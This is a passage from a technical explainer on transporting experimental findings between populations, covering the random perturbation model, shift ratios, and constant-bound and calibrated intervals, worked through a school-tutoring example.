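In general, with d for the vector of differences in means and Σ for the source covariance matrix,

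t_X = √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d / L).

The quantity √(dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d) is the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far apart two averages are when the variables are correlated. This version of t_X stays the same if the analyst replaces income and education with their sum and difference, but adding irrelevant covariates still changes it because L increases.

The correction requires estimating the whole covariance matrix. With a dozen covariates, that means 78 variances and covariances, which is many to estimate from a site with 170 participants. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler used the simple formula in their analysis because the covariates in their data had low correlations.

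## Why visible shift might limit unseen shift

In the replication data, conditional shifts were usually smaller than covariate shifts on a standardized scale. This pattern helps with a new population only if there is reason to expect it there too. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler suggest one reason, which they formalize in their random perturbation model. If a population shifts through many small random changes, those changes should affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics about equally, so the shift in the recorded ones indicates the size of the shift in the unrecorded ones.

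### The random perturbation model

Let U stand for everything unrecorded about a person that affects the outcome, such as tutoring in the school example. In the model, the outcome Y is a function of the treatment T, the covariates X, and U, so two people with the same values of all three have the same outcome.

We can divide the source population into M cells of equal size according to X and U. If M = 100, each cell holds 1% of California's students. With the earlier numbers for grades and tutoring, 20 cells contain lower-grade students without a tutor, 20 contain lower-grade students with a tutor, 6 contain higher-grade students without a tutor, and 54 contain higher-grade students with a tutor. Within each of these four groups, the cells differ in other characteristics, such as age and income.

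Each cell m has a positive random weight W_m. The weights are independent and come from the same distribution. The cell's share of the target population is

Q(C_m) = W_m / (W_1 + … + W_M).

The mix of people inside a cell stays the same. Experimenters assign the treatment with the same probability in both populations, independently of X and U.

Suppose each weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The total weight of the 40 lower-grade cells, relative to the rest, determines the share of New York students with lower grades, so it produces a covariate shift. The split of that total between tutored and untutored cells determines the tutoring rate among lower-grade students, so it produces a conditional shift. Both shifts come from the same random weights, and neither tends in a particular direction.

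Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler have in mind sites whose researchers try to run the same study but cannot recruit exactly the same kinds of people. The limit is the same whether we perturb the source to obtain the target, the target to obtain the source, or a third population to obtain both.

### The limit theorem

Let ψ be any function of one person's data with finite variance. Compare its average in a sample of n_P people from the source with its average in a sample of n_Q people from the target. According to the distributional central limit theorem, as M, n_P and n_Q grow in proportion to one another, the difference between the two averages becomes approximately normal with mean zero and variance

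(1/n_P + 1/n_Q)·Var_P(ψ) + δ²·Var_P(E_P[ψ | X, U]), where δ² = Var(W) / (M·E[W]²).

The part with the sample sizes is ordinary sampling error, which would be present even if the populations were identical. The part with δ² is the effect of the perturbation. It involves only E_P[ψ | X, U], the average of ψ over treatment assignment for a person with given characteristics, because the weights change who is in the population but not how treatment is assigned.

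Both the preprint and the journal article print the theorem with E[W²] in place of Var(W). The proof in Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler's 2024 preprint gives the variance. The printed formula can't be right, because if every weight equals 1, the target is identical to the source and δ² should be zero, but the formula gives 1/M.

A sketch of the proof shows where δ² comes from. Let a_m be the average of ψ in cell m, and let ā be the average of all the a_m, which equals E_P[ψ] because the cells have equal size. Then

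E_Q[ψ] − E_P[ψ] = Σ W_m(a_m − ā) / Σ W_m = {(1/M) Σ (W_m − E[W])(a_m − ā)} / W̄,

where W̄ is the average weight. Subtracting E[W] changes nothing, because the deviations a_m − ā sum to zero. The expression in braces is an average of M independent terms with mean zero. Its variance is Var(W)/M times the variance of the cell averages, and it is approximately normal provided that no handful of cells accounts for most of the variation. As the cells become finer, the variance of the cell averages approaches Var_P(E_P[ψ | X, U]). Meanwhile W̄ approaches E[W], which puts E[W]² in the denominator of δ². Drawing the two samples then adds the sampling error.

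With 100 cells and weights of 0.5 or 1.5, Var(W) is 0.25 and δ² is 0.0025, so a standardized mean typically moves by 0.05. The share of lower-grade students would typically move by about 2.4 percentage points. New York's increase from 40% to 70% is about twelve times as large.

Even the more modest version of the example, with four covariates and t_X = 0.274, requires a strong perturbation. With 400 students in each state, sampling error contributes 0.005 to the expected value of t_X², so δ² would be about 0.07. Weights of 0.5 or 1.5 give that value only with three or four cells, which is too few for the normal approximation. With 100 cells, the standard deviation of the weights would have to be about 2.6 times their mean, so a few cells would make up much of New York. The theorem is therefore a better guide to small shifts than to large ones. This is consistent with its assumptions, under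 which M grows in proportion to the sample sizes and the shift is about as large as the sampling error.

The variance in the theorem is across target populations that might have arisen. New York's actual conditional part is fixed, but the model treats it as one draw from those possibilities. Random-effects meta-analysis treats the true effects at different sites similarly, but it needs many sites to estimate how much they vary. Here one source and one target are enough, because each covariate gives a separate indication of the same δ².

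### From the theorem to the shift ratio

For a covariate, ψ is X_ℓ itself. Treatment assignment plays no part in it, so the perturbation acts on its whole variance. After division by its standard deviation, the difference in means has variance 1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ². Averaging the squares of L uncorrelated differences gives

t_X² ≈ (1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²) · χ²_L / L,

where χ²_L is a chi-square variable, the sum of L squared standard normal variables. With many covariates, χ²_L / L is close to 1.

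For the conditional shift, ψ is φ − φ_P(X), the part of the score that the covariates do not predict. If we ignore the error in estimating φ_P, the theorem gives

t_Y|X² ≈ (1/n_P + 1/n_Q + κδ²) · χ²_1, where κ = Var_P(E_P[ψ | X, U]) / Var_P(ψ).

The factor κ is the share of the residual variance that reflects who people are rather than which treatment they received. It lies between 0 and 1 because averaging over treatment assignment cannot increase a variance. The standardized conditional shift is therefore no more likely to exceed any given threshold than the standardized difference in a single covariate. In a particular pair of populations, the conditional shift may still be larger.

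Since ψ is uncorrelated with the covariates, the two measures are approximately independent for a given δ². The shift ratio r is therefore approximately

√{(1/n_P + 1/n_Q + κδ²) / (1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²)}

times a Student's t variable with L degrees of freedom. The independence may seem to contradict the idea that t_X predicts the conditional shift. But δ² is unknown and differs from one pair of populations to another, and t_X is informative because it helps to estimate δ². If an analyst already knew δ², a large t_X would be no further reason to expect a large conditional shift.

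When κ = 1, the square root equals 1 and r has the same distribution as for identical populations, so the model alone does not guarantee that 95% of ratios lie between −1 and 1.

### Constant effects and plain means

For a treatment effect, E_P[φ | X, U] is the person's own gain from the treatment, so the numerator of κ is the variance of individual gains that the covariates do not predict. In the school example, half of the lower-grade students gain 20 points and half gain nothing, so their gains have a variance of 100. One in ten higher-grade students gains 20 points and the rest gain nothing, so their gains have a variance of 36. The weighted average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 36 = 61.6. The residual variance s² is about 900, so κ is about 0.07.

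If the programme added exactly 6 points for every student, κ would be 0. The score φ would still vary a great deal, because treated and untreated students contribute very different values. But changing the mix of students could not change the average gain, so the two states' estimates would differ only by sampling error.

At the other extreme, suppose the goal is to estimate the mean test score of New York's students without the programme. Then φ = Y, and a student's score depends only on X and U. Averaging over treatment assignment leaves φ unchanged, so κ is 1. Unrecorded characteristics shift the mean score as strongly as they would shift a typical covariate.

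The table compares the three cases with 400 students in each state and δ² = 0.07. "Typical" means the root mean square over possible target populations.

| Quantity of interest | κ | Typical conditional shift | Typical difference in one covariate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, the same for everyone | 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Gain that depends on tutoring | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Mean score | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

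In the tutoring case, the true conditional part would typically be about 2.1 points in either direction, so New York A's −2.8 and New York B's +2.0 would both be ordinary values.

Treatment effects have some protection against a large κ. If half the students receive the programme and the analyst centres the scores, κ can exceed one half only when students who would score above average with the programme tend to score below average without it. That would be unusual for a school programme. But this protection, like the small values of t_Y|X discussed earlier, comes from dividing by a large s.

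### Shifts that have a direction

In the model, chance alone decides which cells grow, but many differences between populations have a systematic cause. Suppose New York offers the programme only to students without a tutor, and the researchers have no record of this rule. The conditional part is then 12.4 points, about six times the typical value, as in the earlier example where nobody in New York had a tutor. The recorded covariates might hardly change, since students of any age or income could lack a tutor.

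Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler exclude deliberately different recruitment from the model's scope. In their example, one site recruits university students and another recruits only middle-aged participants. Recruitment there depends on a recorded covariate, so t_X becomes very large and would allow an enormous conditional shift. Reweighting also fails because the populations lack overlap. The panels that Krefeld-Schwalb and her colleagues chose for their diversity are a milder case. For these, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler suggest a mixture of a deliberate shift and a random one that affects everything. Jin and Rothenhäusler later built a model with both components.

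Quota sampling has the opposite effect, since it can bring t_X close to zero without reducing the unseen differences. In the model, quotas fix the total weight of the cells in each visible group, so the weights are no longer independent. The split between tutored and untutored students within each group is still random, and the conditional part could still be about 2 points. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler suggest a worst-case analysis for data like these.

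The independence of the weights matters even when nobody controls recruitment. Suppose the 100 cells form ten blocks by family income, and a local recession changes all the weights in a block together. Income then varies as if there were only ten cells, so its δ² is ten times as large. A characteristic with the same average in every block doesn't shift. If income is among the recorded covariates and tutoring is unrelated to it, t_X overestimates the conditional shift. If nobody recorded income but income determines who has a tutor, t_X is too small.

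Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, call the assumption of independent, identically distributed weights strong. They apply the model to data that change over time and let each cell's weight depend on its own past, so that recent periods can resemble the present more than distant ones do. Within a period, the weights of different cells remain independent. They also apply the model only to what remains after accounting for trends, seasons and other predictable changes. For two schools, the equivalent would be to list the known differences in admission rules and local services before treating the rest as random.

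### One strength for every variable

The theorem uses the same δ² for every function of the data. We can learn δ² for the outcome from the covariates only if they share the same δ², which we cannot check without outcomes from the target population.

The argument does not require the cells. In a supplement to their article, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler show that a more conventional random-effects model can produce a similar pattern. This model uses random parameters to describe the distributions of X and U at each site, and the pattern appears when the two sets of parameters have comparable variances. So the crucial premise is that unrecorded modifiers vary between populations about as much as recorded covariates do.

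For some quantities, the conclusion holds even if this premise is far from true. If the modifiers had their own perturbation strength δ_U², the conditional shift would still typically be smaller as long as κδ_U² were below δ². With κ = 0.07, δ_U² could be about 14 times δ², so the modifiers' standardized means could shift almost four times as much as those of the covariates. For a plain mean, κ = 1, so δ_U² would have to be below δ².

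Researchers usually record demographics because they are easy to collect, but demographics are not a representative sample of everything that affects an outcome. Two schools may have students of almost identical age and sex but very different access to tutors. Adding covariates makes the estimate of δ² more stable, but it helps with this problem only if the added variables behave more like the missing ones.

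### Changes in the treatment or the measurement

The weights change how common each kind of person is, but not what the programme does for a given person or how the test measures it.

Suppose New York shortens the programme, so that a student without a tutor gains 10 points instead of 20. Even if both states had identical students, the average gain would fall from 5.2 to 2.6 points. The conditional part would be −2.6, and all the covariate differences would be zero. Collecting more background information on the students would not reveal the change, because the students do not differ.

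A change in measurement can have the same effect. If New York's graders took five points off every score, the mean score would fall by five points, but the difference between treated and untreated students would not change. If they used a scale that stretched all differences by 20%, the estimated gain would rise by 20%.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler include random deviations from the experimental protocol among the changes their model describes. This makes sense for deviations that occur to some extent at both sites. If some teachers at each school skip a session, U can include the student's teacher, and a change in how many students have such teachers is a change in weights. A deviation that affects everyone at one site and nobody at the other does not fit the model, because every cell in the target must already exist in the source. Reweighting Californians who took the full programme cannot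 produce students who took a shorter one.

They also assume that everyone complies with the assigned treatment, and they exclude deliberate changes to materials, procedures or the assignment mechanism from the model. The best evidence about these changes is usually information about the study itself, such as attendance records and scoring instructions.

### A related argument in economics

Economists have long made a similar argument about omitted variables in studies without random assignment. *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2005) studies whether attending a Catholic high school makes American students more likely to graduate. Students at these schools differ from others in family background and earlier achievement, and probably in ways that surveys miss. The paper finds that selection on the missing variables would have to be about three and a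 half times as strong as selection on the recorded ones to account for the whole estimated effect on graduation.

Their benchmark of equal selection requires the recorded variables to resemble a random sample of all the variables that affect the outcome. There must be many recorded and many unrecorded variables, and no single one may dominate. Under some further conditions on how the variables are related, the difference between Catholic school students and others in the unobserved part of the outcome, divided by the variance of that part, equals the same ratio for the observed part. They thought unobserved selection was probably weaker, partly because some of the unobserved part comes from events after the choice of school, which could not have influenced that choice. The factor κ has a similar role for populations, since the noise from random assignment adds to s but cannot differ systematically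 between California and New York.

*Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (Oster, 2019) turned the idea into a widely used calculation. An analyst records how much adding controls changes the estimate and R², then extrapolates to a regression that also includes the missing variables. To do this, the analyst must choose the ratio of unobserved to observed selection and the R² that the full regression would reach. Oster proposed a ratio of 1 as a limit and a maximum R² of 1.3 times the value with controls. She chose 1.3 by checking how often findings from randomized studies would survive.

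The two arguments lead to different corrections. Equal selection implies a correction with a definite sign. In the school example, the covariate part of +2.4 points would come from a variance in gains of 15.4, so the unrecorded variance of 61.6 would imply a conditional part of 2.4 × 61.6/15.4 = +9.6 points. An analyst would then raise the estimate for New York from 7.6 to 17.2. Under random perturbation, the conditional part is as likely to be negative as positive, so the estimate stays at 7.6 and only its uncertainty grows. A signed correction can fail badly when the shifts are unrelated, as in New York A, where the two parts have opposite signs.

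Critics of the economic argument have concentrated on how to compare recorded and missing variables. Survey designers choose what to record, so the recorded variables are rarely a random sample of all the variables. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, object that the usual methods work poorly when missing variables are correlated with the controls. An analyst can redefine a missing variable as the part that the controls do not predict, but a ratio of 1 then no longer has its natural meaning. Masten and Poirier also found that the amount of unobserved selection needed to reverse an estimate's sign can be much smaller than the amount Oster's measure requires to bring the estimate to zero.

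Some of this applies here too. The residual φ − φ_P(X) is uncorrelated with the covariates in California by construction, so whatever grades predict about tutoring is attributed to grades. If grades and tutoring are related differently in New York, that difference becomes part of the conditional shift. The claim about populations is easier to check, however, because multi-site experiments eventually reveal the target outcomes, while economists can rarely measure the variables their surveys missed.

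### Later checks of the model

Recent checks have mostly used normal quantile plots. An analyst standardizes the differences in means between two populations, sorts them, and plots them against the values expected from a standard normal distribution. If the populations are identical, the points should follow a line with slope 1. Under random perturbation, the line should still be straight but steeper, because δ² adds the same variance to every difference.

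Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, made such plots for daily sales of 50 items at ten stores from 2013 to 2017. They compared one store with the others, using uncorrelated combinations of the covariates and the sales figures. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which was steeper than sampling error would produce. This check goes further than one based on covariates alone because the combinations included the outcome. But each pair of stores supplies only as many points as there are variables, and sales on neighbouring days are often correlated. This correlation can make the line steeper even if the stores don't differ, because sampling error alone gives a slope of 1 only when records are independent. Zhang and Rothenhäusler cite similar patterns in a gene-expression dataset.

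Jin and Rothenhäusler examined the deliberately varied panels in 2026. They first removed the covariates that seemed to have shifted systematically, and whatever those covariates predicted about the rest. In five representative pairs of panels, the remaining differences were approximately normal, and other pairs gave similar results. This result was somewhat likely in advance, because the procedure identifies systematic covariates partly by their unusually large differences. They also propose a formal warning rule, which rejects the model if any standardized difference exceeds about 2.8 when ten covariates are left after the correction.

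A straight line for the covariates is weak evidence that outcomes have the same δ². To test this, Jin and Rothenhäusler estimated δ² from the covariates, used it to build intervals for the target outcome, and compared them with the actual results. Coverage was reliable in the Pipeline data. This is consistent with outcomes and covariates sharing one δ², but it would also happen if the outcomes had shifted less than the covariates. In the income data from American states, the intervals improved on ordinary reweighting but still missed too often for several target states, including California, New York and Tennessee. Jin and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that outcomes there may have shifted more than covariates, and suggest trying larger values of δ² for the outcome.

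Rothenhäusler co-authored all these studies, so checks by other groups would be valuable. The income data are the least controlled of these datasets, and the parameter is a plain mean, for which the model leaves no margin between the two shifts.

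## The constant-bound interval

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler propose the constant bound for cases where the analyst knows only the target population's covariates. If the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift on the standardized scale, the analyst can still build an interval for the target result.

### From the ratio to an interval

The estimated shift ratio is

r̂ = (θ̂_Q − θ̂_w) / (t_X·s),

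where t_X and s are also estimates. The constant bound is the assumption that −1 ≤ r̂ ≤ 1. Multiplying by t_X·s, which is positive, and adding θ̂_w gives

θ̂_w − t_X·s ≤ θ̂_Q ≤ θ̂_w + t_X·s.

The analyst can compute everything here except θ̂_Q, the estimate that a New York study would produce. This step uses only algebra, so the interval can exclude θ̂_Q only if r̂ falls outside the assumed range. Other limits r_L and r_U give an interval from θ̂_w + r_L·t_X·s to θ̂_w + r_U·t_X·s, which may not be symmetric around θ̂_w.

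### The procedure

The procedure uses cross-fitting, in which analysts fit a model to one part of the sample and apply it to another part. They rotate the parts until everyone has a prediction from a model that did not use their data. In outline, the steps are:

1. Choose the covariates before looking at how much they differ between the populations. For a treatment effect, subtract the overall source mean from every outcome, then compute φ for each person in the source.
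2. For each covariate, divide the difference in means by the source standard deviation. Square the results, average them and take the square root to get t_X. If the covariates are strongly correlated, use the version based on the Mahalanobis distance.
3. Split the source sample at random into equal groups, called folds. Five is a common choice.
4. For each fold, fit the regression φ̂_P to the source people in the other folds. Fit the weights ŵ to those same people and the target's covariates.
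5. With these models, compute a doubly robust estimate for the fold. This is the average of φ̂_P over the target's covariates, plus the average of ŵ·(φ − φ̂_P) over the source people in the fold. Average the estimates from all the folds to get θ̂_w.
6. For every source person, take the residual φ − φ̂_P from the model that left that person out. Square the residuals, average them without weights and take the square root to get s.
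7. Report θ̂_w ± t_X·s.

Without cross-fitting, s would be too small, because a flexible regression partly fits the noise in its own data. If an analyst fits a regression with 30 terms to data from 100 people, s comes out about 16% too small, and the interval is too narrow by the same proportion. With five-fold cross-fitting, however, each regression uses only 80 people and predicts the others poorly, so s comes out about 27% too large. Both errors shrink as the sample grows or the regression becomes simpler.

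Centering the outcomes in step 1 also affects the width. In the school example, the interval would be more than four times as wide without centering.

### A worked interval

Suppose we measure an outcome in units of its standard deviation and half the people in the trial receive the treatment, so s is about 2.0. Suppose also that the reweighted estimate θ̂_w is 0.40. For the four covariates in the earlier example, t_X is 0.274. The half-width is then 0.274 × 2.0 = 0.55, and the interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.95. A study in the target population could find a slightly harmful effect, or one more than twice the reweighted estimate.

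With 100 people at each site, the 95% interval that assumes no shift has a half-width of 1.96 × 2.0 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.55, almost the same as the constant-bound interval's. Allowing for an unseen shift therefore makes the interval no wider here, although its center moves from θ̂_P to θ̂_w.

### What determines the width

The half-width is proportional to both t_X and s. Sample size affects it mainly through t_X, because sampling error makes the covariate means differ even when the populations do not. Under the random perturbation model, t_X² is typically about v + δ², where v = 1/n_P + 1/n_Q. The table gives typical half-widths for s = 2.0 and many covariates.

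| People per site | No-shift interval | Constant bound, identical populations | Constant bound, δ² = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.47 |

When the populations differ, larger samples barely narrow the constant-bound interval, which is appropriate because they do not reduce the conditional shift. When the populations are identical, the constant-bound interval is too narrow. It is only about half as wide as the no-shift interval, which assumes the populations are identical and has the right width for sampling error alone.

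The formula has no separate term for sampling error. If chance or quota sampling lowered t_X to 0.05, the half-width would be 0.10, even though the difference between two trials of 100 people has a standard error of 0.28. A simple safeguard is to report the covariate-shift interval, which includes sampling error, whenever it is wider.

With few covariates, t_X is also noisy. Suppose δ² is 0.055, each site has 100 people and there are four uncorrelated covariates. In the middle 80% of cases, the half-width would range from about 0.28 to 0.76, even though the perturbation is equally strong in all of them. With ten covariates, the range would be about 0.38 to 0.69. Adding covariates steadies the estimate only if they shift about as much as the others. For example, adding the twelve covariates from the earlier table, which did not differ between the populations, would halve the interval's width.

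The trial's design affects s. If one person in five received the treatment instead of one in two, φ would give each treated person's outcome more weight. This would raise s to about 2.6 and the half-width to about 0.70, even if neither population changed.

The analyst can also change s by choosing a different score for the same treatment effect. Suppose the covariates predict half the variance in students' test scores but almost none of the variation in their gains. In a treatment-effect score, φ_P(X) is the average gain for students with covariates X, so good predictions of test scores do not by themselves reduce s. But in step 1 the analyst could subtract each student's predicted test score instead of the overall mean. This shifts treated and untreated test scores equally at each value of X, so the average gain stays the same while s falls to about 1.4. If θ̂_w is still 0.40, the interval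 now runs from about 0.01 to 0.79 and excludes zero.

Part of this narrowing is legitimate, because the target estimate has less sampling error if New York's analysts adjust their scores in the same way. But the conditional part is still the same number of points, which makes a narrower interval more likely to miss. Analysts should therefore choose both the score and the covariates in advance.

### The constant 1 has no confidence level

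An ordinary 95% interval uses the multiplier 1.96, and a 99% interval uses 2.58. The constant-bound formula has no multiplier that depends on the nominal level, so the intervals that Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler label as 95% would be identical at 80%. To find how often r̂ lies between −1 and 1, we need its distribution.

They do not state this distribution, but it follows from their published equations, as shown earlier, if we ignore the error in estimating φ_P and the extra noise from weighting. The numerator of the ratio, (θ̂_Q − θ̂_w)/s, has variance v + κδ², where κ is the share of the residual variance that comes from who people are rather than which treatment they received. The squared denominator, t_X², is typically about v + δ².

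With L uncorrelated covariates, the ratio is approximately a rescaled Student's t variable with L degrees of freedom:

r̂ ≈ √{(v + κδ²)/(v + δ²)} · t_L,

and the constant-bound interval contains the target's estimate with probability

P( |t_L| ≤ √{(v + δ²)/(v + κδ²)} ).

The table uses this formula with 100 people per site, so v = 0.02. It also uses δ² = 0.055, which makes the typical t_X 0.274, as in the worked example.

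| Case | 4 covariates | 10 covariates | Very many covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| κ = 0.5 | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| κ = 1 | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| No shift at all | 63% | 66% | 68% |

The 68% is the probability that a normal variable falls within one standard deviation of its mean. With many covariates and κ = 1, t_X·s estimates the standard deviation of θ̂_Q − θ̂_w, so the interval extends one standard deviation on either side. The same is true when the populations are identical, since sampling error then affects both measures equally. Coverage is lower with few covariates because t_X is sometimes too small by chance. With weights as uneven as those in the school example, noise from weighting would lower the figures in the right-hand column by roughly one or two more points.

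*Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022) derives a similar t distribution for a different problem, in which an analyst has one dataset and several estimates of the same quantity, such as regressions with different sets of control variables. In the paper's model, random perturbation makes these estimates disagree more than sampling error alone would, so the spread among K uncorrelated estimates indicates the strength of the perturbation. The error of the averaged estimate, divided by a suitable measure of the spread, follows a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The paper's interval multiplies that measure by the t quantile for the chosen confidence level. The constant bound also uses observed variation to gauge an unobserved error, but its multiplier is 1 at every confidence level.

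### Coverage in practical use

The same interval contains θ_Q, the true average in New York, somewhat more often than it contains the estimate from a future trial, because New York's sampling error affects the estimate but not θ_Q. With very many covariates and the same v and δ², the probability that the interval contains θ_Q is about 99% for κ = 0, 84% for κ = 0.5 and 72% for κ = 1.

The interval can cover a future trial's estimate less often than it covers estimates in tests on replication data. In those tests, the same participants at the target site supply both the covariates and the hidden outcomes. A school system, however, might have background records on 10,000 students and plan a trial with 100 of them. The target covariate means would then have almost no sampling error, which makes t_X smaller, but the trial's estimate would be as noisy as before. If the populations were identical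 and the source had 100 people, the interval would contain the trial's estimate only about 52% of the time.

### What the theoretical justification supports

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler describe the limits −1 and 1 as theoretically justified under their random perturbation model. They argue that the squared conditional-shift measure is stochastically smaller than the squared standardized difference in a single covariate, meaning it is no more likely than that squared difference to exceed any given threshold.

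That argument compares two distributions, but the interval's coverage depends on which of two values is larger in a given pair of populations. Suppose two people each roll a fair die. Neither roll is more likely than the other to exceed any given number, so each is stochastically smaller than the other in the weak sense used here. Yet the first roll is higher than the second in 15 of the 36 possible outcomes. Similarly, with one covariate and κ = 1, the two shift measures are independent and have the same distribution, so the conditional shift is larger half the time and the constant-bound interval has 50% coverage.

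The model does justify a weaker claim. Since κ cannot exceed 1, coverage is at least P(|t_L| ≤ 1), which is 50% for one covariate, 63% for four and 68% for very many. To reach 95%, t_X·s has to be at least 1.96 standard deviations of θ̂_Q − θ̂_w, even with so many covariates that t_X has no noise. This requires

v + δ² ≥ 3.84·(v + κδ²).

The inequality fails if κ is above about 0.26, however strong the perturbation. Even if κ is zero, the inequality holds only if δ² is at least 2.8 times v. The constant bound can therefore reach 95% coverage for treatment effects whose unpredicted variation is mostly noise, provided that the populations differ by clearly more than sampling error. For a plain mean, where κ = 1, coverage under purely random perturbation never exceeds about 68%.

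### Why observed coverage can still be high

In the replication projects, the constant-bound intervals nevertheless reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. This is compatible with the derivation because most of those hypotheses concern treatment effects, for which κ may be small. In the school example, κ is about 0.07. With δ² = 0.055 and four covariates, the formula gives 85% coverage for 100 people per site and 94% for 400. With very many covariates, it gives 92% and 99%.

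Coverage can also be high because the covariates shift more than they would under random perturbation. Sites in different countries, or sites that recruit from different kinds of panel, may differ systematically in age or education. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler use a mixture of systematic and random shift to explain why their limit was so conservative for the deliberately varied panels. If systematic differences add 0.09 to t_X² and do not change the conditional shift, then with very many covariates, coverage rises from 68% to 86% at κ = 1 and from 79% to 94% at κ = 0.5. The replication projects may contain a milder mixture of this kind, since their sites recruited different kinds of participants.

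The unrecorded modifiers may also vary less between sites than demographics do. Careful replicators keep the materials and procedures the same, but they have less control over who lives nearby. If the modifiers did not shift, coverage would match the κ = 0 row of the table, even for a plain mean.

High overall coverage cannot distinguish between these explanations. Hypotheses about a single mean, a minority of those in the Pipeline project, would be more informative because a small κ cannot explain high coverage for them. High coverage would have to come from larger shifts in the covariates or smaller shifts in the modifiers. The distinction matters for a new application because an analyst can often judge from the design whether κ is likely to be small, but has no outcomes to check how far the modifiers have shifted.

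## Replacing the constant with a calibrated multiplier

The constant bound has no confidence level because it does not account for how much the shift ratio r̂ varies between pairs of populations. Analysts can learn about that variation from earlier studies that measured outcomes at several sites. Without such studies, they can estimate the perturbation strength δ² from the covariates and rely on the random perturbation model for the rest.

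### Quantiles from earlier studies

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler use earlier studies to set the multipliers, a method they call data-adaptive calibration. For each earlier hypothesis and each ordered pair of sites that tested it, the analyst computes the ratio r̂ from the outcomes at both sites. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these ratios become r_L and r_U, and the interval runs from θ̂_w + r_L·t_X·s to θ̂_w + r_U·t_X·s.

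In the worked example, θ̂_w is 0.40 and t_X·s is 0.55. If the earlier ratios had quantiles of −0.6 and 0.7, the interval would run from 0.07 to 0.78 and exclude zero, whereas the interval from the constant bound included it. With quantiles of −1.5 and 1.7, it would run from −0.42 to 1.33.

The earlier data can relate to the new task in three ways:

| New task | Earlier outcomes | r must behave alike across |
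|---|---|---|
| A new hypothesis at the same sites | Other hypotheses at those sites | Hypotheses |
| The same hypothesis at new sites | That hypothesis at other sites | Sites |
| A new hypothesis at new sites | Other hypotheses at other sites | Hypotheses and sites |

The two schools would be in the top row if both had already taken part in trials of other programmes, and in the middle row if schools in several other states had tried this programme.

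Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler concentrate on new hypotheses at the same sites. They randomly chose some hypotheses to serve as the earlier ones, took the quantiles from those, and built intervals for the rest. They repeated this with ten random orderings. Coverage was close to 95% in both replication projects, and results were similar in the other two cases.

In the deliberately varied panels of Krefeld-Schwalb and her colleagues, the shift ratios were so small that the constant bound gave very wide intervals. With only four hypotheses, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler calibrated on a random subset of the 13 panels and tested on the others. The calibrated intervals were much shorter and remained valid.

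### What has to stay the same

This method treats r̂ as a pivot, a quantity whose distribution does not depend on anything unknown. The covariate and conditional shifts may be large for one pair of sites and small for another, as long as they grow together. In the appendices to their 2024 preprint, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler compare the quantiles of r̂ across hypotheses and find them fairly stable.

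Under the random perturbation model, r̂ is a pivot only when κ = 1, in which case it follows a t distribution that depends only on the number of covariates. For other values of κ, the spread of r̂ also depends on the size of δ² relative to the sampling error.

This matters when the earlier hypotheses differ in kind from the new one. With 100 people per site, δ² = 0.055 and very many covariates, the earlier hypotheses' quantiles would be about ±1.01 if κ were 0 for all of them. Using these limits to predict a plain mean, for which κ = 1, would give about 69% coverage. If half the earlier hypotheses had κ = 0 and half had κ = 1, the pooled quantiles would be about ±1.65. Coverage would average 95%, but would be 90% for the plain means and nearly 100% for the rest. Calibrating on hypotheses of the same type as the new one, with similar sample sizes and the same list of covariates, is therefore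 safer.

### How much the site pairs can tell

There is less data than the number of ratios suggests. In the Pipeline project, an average of 14 sites tested each hypothesis, which makes 182 ordered pairs per hypothesis. Five hypotheses would give 910 ratios from only 70 studies. About 23 of the ratios lie above the 97.5% quantile. A site with an unusually high result is the target in 13 pairs, so two such results could supply the whole upper tail. The same two sites would also supply most of the lower tail, because each is the source in 13 pairs.

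With very little earlier data, the quantiles tend to be too close to zero, because an observed quantile cannot lie beyond the most extreme ratio in the sample. The range of m independent ratios contains a new one with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1), so an analyst needs 39 to reach 95%. Ratios that share sites provide less information than independent ones. In the preprint's checks, coverage was slightly too low when there were only two earlier hypotheses and sites. These sites came from coordinated projects with a common protocol, and coverage could be much worse with two unrelated earlier trials.

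### Estimating δ² from the covariates

An analyst with no earlier outcomes can still estimate δ², if the covariates and the outcome share the same perturbation strength. Jin and Rothenhäusler choose K functions of the covariates, such as age and age squared, and compare their averages in the two samples. Let D_k be the difference in averages for function k, and let V_P,k and V_Q,k be its sample variances in the source and target. The estimate of δ² is the value that solves

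(1/K) Σ D_k² / {V_P,k/n_P + V_Q,k·(1/n_Q + δ²)} = 1.

The denominator is the variance of D_k expected from sampling error and random perturbation together. At the correct δ², each ratio averages about 1. The left-hand side falls as δ² rises, so bisection can find the solution. If the left-hand side is already below 1 at δ² = 0, sampling error alone can explain the differences, and the estimate of δ² is zero.

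For uncorrelated covariates with the same variance in both populations, the equation simplifies to

δ̂² = t_X² − (1/n_P + 1/n_Q).

In the worked example, t_X² is 0.075. With 100 people at each site, the sampling variance is 0.02, so δ̂² is 0.055.

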